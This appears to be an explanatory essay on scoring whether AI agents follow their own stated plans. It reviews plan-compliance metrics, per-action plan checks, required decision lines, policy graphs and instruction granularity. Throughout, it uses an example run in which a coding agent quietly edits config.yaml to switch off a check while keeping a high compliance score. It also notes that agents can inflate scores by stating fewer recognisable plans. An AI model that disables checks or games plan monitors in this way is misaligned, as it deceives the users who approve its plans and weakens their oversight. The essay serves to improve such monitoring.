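The two tasks differ in difficulty. One is to label a single action from a short list, using written rules that settle most cases. The other is to judge a whole run against a plan in the model's own words, so one doubtful step can change the verdict. If two annotators agreed on 94.5% of individual steps, independently, they would agree on every step of only 71% of six-step plans, which is how often Oota and colleagues' annotators reached the same verdict. Some of the gap between 0.99 and 0.35 therefore comes from judging one action instead of a whole run.

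Fixing the vocabulary still makes the smaller question possible to answer, because Liu and colleagues could write the rules once and apply them to every run.

But high agreement only means that people apply the rules consistently, and the rules can still be wrong for a particular run, as they are for the date-parser run. Under these rules, existing tests don't count as reproduction or validation, so the run's phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5. The test runs form one unplanned phase, so phase fidelity is 4/5 and plan compliance is 0.58. If existing tests did count as reproduction and validation, all four scores would be 1.

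### What four phases leave out

One matching call is enough to satisfy a phase. An agent that writes one trivial test after its patch gets full credit for validation. It can then edit the code again and submit without another test, and its score won't drop, because only the first appearance of each phase counts.

The edit to config.yaml also goes unnoticed. Opening the file counts as navigation, and editing it counts as either patching or a miscellaneous action outside the phases. If the edit counts as patching, the run can still score 1, as it did against the coarse plan. Scoring now misses the same kinds of changes for every agent, which makes scores easier to compare but doesn't help a reviewer find the edit.

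The phases a plan names still determine what counts as a departure. The standard plan did not include running existing tests, but Devstral-small often ran them, and its successful runs averaged 0.80 for phase fidelity, the score a run gets for exactly one unplanned phase. When the plan named those tests, phase fidelity rose to 1.00, but order compliance fell from 0.99 to 0.78 because the new plan put the first test run before navigation and the model tended to navigate first. Overall compliance went from 0.92 to 0.91.

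The longer plan was in the agent's prompt, so it could have changed what the agent did as well as how its runs were scored. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs with it, and Liu and colleagues suspect that lengthy test output early in the run distracted the model. Scoring the existing standard-plan runs against the longer plan would separate the two effects. The date-parser run has a fixed trace, and scoring it against the longer plan raises compliance from 0.58 to 0.69 if call 4 counts as the early test run. The agent then carries out four of the six phases, three of them in order, and does nothing unplanned.

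### A plan for every action

An evaluator could instead require the finest level, with one plan step per call. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. Its "plan" is the next action the agent describes in its reasoning, and the test is whether the agent then takes that action. In one example, the agent planned to tap a + button but opened an app instead.

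Their training method finds cases where the plan was right but the action was wrong. It penalizes the failed action without penalizing the words of the plan, and trains the model towards the correct action. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the number completed rose from 70 to 80. On recorded phone screens where the agent knew only the overall goal, the share of actions that matched the stated plan rose from 83.71% to 89.74%.

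That second gain looks smaller when every screen is counted. A program could judge an output only if it found a plan in the reasoning, and the number of outputs it couldn't judge rose from 226 to 592 of 8,444. Consistent actions rose from 81.5% to 83.4% of all screens. When the agent also received an instruction for each step, the reported rate rose from 86.39% to 87.56%, but the number of consistent actions fell from 7,182 to 7,155. So even at a fixed level, an agent can score higher by stating fewer plans that a program can recognize.

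Extracting the plan is also still error-prone at this level. If the agent mentions a "Home" tab inside an app, the program may record a plan to press the phone's home button. If the agent ends its reasoning by discussing a later step, the program may record that step as the plan for the current one.

The larger problem is that a plan for the next action covers very little. Before call 10 in the date-parser run, the agent could have written "switch off the check in config.yaml" and then done it. All 12 calls would match their plans, and the user who approved the original plan would learn nothing from the perfect score. Cai and colleagues also compared their method with a version that didn't protect correct plans. They used 30 screens, chosen because the original model had failed to carry out a valid plan on them. On 24 of them, both versions acted consistently with their own plans, but the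 version without protection had a correct plan on only 13.

### A required decision line

Requiring the decision to be stated in a fixed format can reduce extraction errors without changing the plan's level of detail. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared each model's stated decision with its action. When a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision, the measured mismatch rate was 26.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the prompt required a separate line with the word DECISION and one of the allowed actions, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%.

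Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the search program. When a player considers calling but then prefers to raise, the response mentions both actions, and the program often picked the wrong one. The program also found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's responses, compared with 95% for the required line, so the two rates cover somewhat different decisions.

The required line comes just before the action, so it is fairly easy for the two to agree. In a separate experiment, Haiku wrote down its estimated chances and the rule for choosing an action before it stated its decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, Haiku's decision broke the rule it had just stated, nearly always by being too cautious. Its action then matched the faulty decision, so an evaluator who compared only the decision and the action would miss these errors.

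For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to attach a plan step number to every tool call. This would settle ambiguous cases such as call 4. The agent would then be writing its own mapping, and it could wrongly label the edit to config.yaml "step 3: edit the function". But a reviewer could check that label against the file name, which is easier than working out a mapping from scratch.

### Turning instructions into a program

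A third approach makes it harder for the agent to depart from its plan, instead of measuring departures afterwards. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) converts written instructions, such as an airline's booking policy, into a graph of steps and conditions. A language model identifies the actions and conditions, and ordinary code assembles them. During the run, a controller shows the agent one step at a time and moves on only if the result passes a check.

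The evaluation covered 120 tasks and 25 combinations of agent program and model. Average success rose from 43.2% to 73.1%, and the best combination went from 50.0% to 83.3%. In a comparison on 85 tasks, following the graph raised success from 40.0% to 70.6%, and checking each step added another 3.5 points. The average time per task rose from 145 to 360 seconds.

With COVENANT, the share of runs with a failure caused by departing from the instructions fell from 51.0% to 22.6%. This is weaker evidence about fidelity than it seems, because a language model checked for departures only in runs that had failed. It attributed 90% of failures to a departure without COVENANT and 84% with it, so most of the drop reflects fewer failures. A run that skipped a required confirmation and still passed would not count as a departure.

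The compiled graph fixes the level of detail, but it may not match the instructions. Wang and colleagues prove that the graph allows the same paths as the tree of steps the code builds it from, but they can't guarantee that the language model read the instructions correctly when identifying those steps. On airline tasks, for example, success fell by 4 points. In one task, the agent had to cancel every reservation that met a condition, but the graph had no explicit way to represent that repetition, and the agent often cancelled only one.

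*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models told to do something for every item on a list often do it for only some of them. Its plans are written in ordinary language with a few reserved words, including FORALL, which makes the program repeat a step for every item. The plan's author has to know when to use FORALL, but a reader can see whether it's there.

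### How the level affects the agent's performance

Fixing the level makes scores easier to compare, but it may also change how well agents perform the task. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated household robots on 20 tasks, such as cleaning shoes and making tea. Each task had instructions at several levels of detail. A fine instruction might tell the robot to move towards the sink, while a coarse one might tell it only to reduce the number of plates outside the cabinet. The instruction changed as the robot made progress.

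They compared levels across tasks by width, the largest number of facts the robot must keep track of at once to carry out an instruction. Walking to a rag has a width of 1. Soaking it has a width of 3 if the robot must be at the sink, holding the rag, with the tap on. Width was the only one of four measures that consistently predicted lower success; the others were counts of words, objects and action verbs.

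They then trained robots on fine, medium or coarse instructions, or on mixtures, with these levels defined relative to each task. Robots trained and tested at the same level did well with fine instructions, worst with medium ones and better again with coarse ones, which is a U-shaped effect. Success rates by the width of the test instruction were:

| Training instructions | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
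| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine only | 34.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Medium only | 12.2% | 22.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Coarse only | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 22.9% |
| Equal mixture | 42.7% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 28.6% |
| Mostly fine | 50.2% | 53.3% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Mostly medium | 44.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 29.5% |
| Mostly coarse | 55.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 37.1% |

Success seems to recover at the coarse end partly because the robots ignore the instructions. Removing the instructions lowered success by 36.3 points for robots trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. Coarse instructions are easier to guess from what the robot sees, so it needs to learn less about what the words mean. An agent's actions can therefore fit a coarse plan that had little influence on them.

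These robots learned to follow instructions that someone else had written, and a coding agent that writes its own plan may not show the same U-shape. The result still supports testing several levels before imposing one, especially because evaluators might otherwise choose a middle level as a compromise. Every mixture of levels also beat every single level at all four widths in the table, which is evidence against training agents on plans at only one level, even if evaluators score them at one level.

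### Who should choose the level, and for which tasks

The choice of level can favour some agents over others. If a benchmark requires the four standard phases, Devstral-small scores high because it already works that way by default, while a model that follows instructions equally well but has different defaults must change its behaviour to score as high. An evaluator could check for this by also scoring agents on a reordered plan, as Liu and colleagues did.

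One level is also unlikely to suit every task. On 31 harder bugs from SWE-bench Pro, plan compliance was 13% lower on average across all the settings. Agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and relied on the project's existing tests instead. Outside programming, the phases have to change. Liu and colleagues suggest observation, research, hypothesis, experiment and analysis for a scientific agent, but a score of 0.8 on those five phases may not mean the same as 0.8 on the four used for programming.

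Requiring every plan to have the same number of layers, such as two, wouldn't solve this. Huang and colleagues reject the number of layers as a measure of detail because it depends on the task's structure. In their benchmark, the instructions for opening packages never exceed a width of 1, while those for cleaning a kitchen reach 5.

Who should set the level depends on who will use the score. Someone comparing agents needs the same level for all of them and can accept that it suits some agents better than others. A user who approves a plan needs detail about the actions that could do harm, but may not care how the agent searches for a bug.

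### Detail that follows the stakes

For that user, it makes more sense to fix a rule about detail than a number of steps. The rule could be that a plan may describe reading and testing broadly, but must name every file the agent will change and every action it can't undo. Reading files that contain passwords would also need a separate mention. For the date-parser task, such a plan might be:

1. read the project's files and run its tests to find the fault
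2. edit dates.py
3. run the tests to check the change
4. submit

The agent carried out all four steps, and the plan covers every one of its 12 calls except the edit to config.yaml. It covers the second edit to dates.py and the extra test runs, and it covers opening config.yaml because reading was allowed. The permissive alignment score is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94. A score that high would not raise concern, so the evaluator should still report the uncovered call itself.

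Part of this mapping also doesn't need a judge. A program can compare the project's files before and after each call and list the ones that changed, even if the agent does everything through scripts. Other effects are harder to classify. The same kind of web request might look up a price or place an order, so someone has to decide in advance which requests count as consequential.

An agent that doesn't yet know which file it will edit could first explore with read-only access, then state its planned changes before making any. Claude Code's plan mode works roughly this way.

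No published experiment appears to have tested plans whose level of detail depends on the stakes. Such a rule also makes plans somewhat less comparable, because a task that changes 20 files needs a longer plan than a task that changes one. But the extra length would reflect how much the agent intends to change, which the person approving the plan has reason to know.
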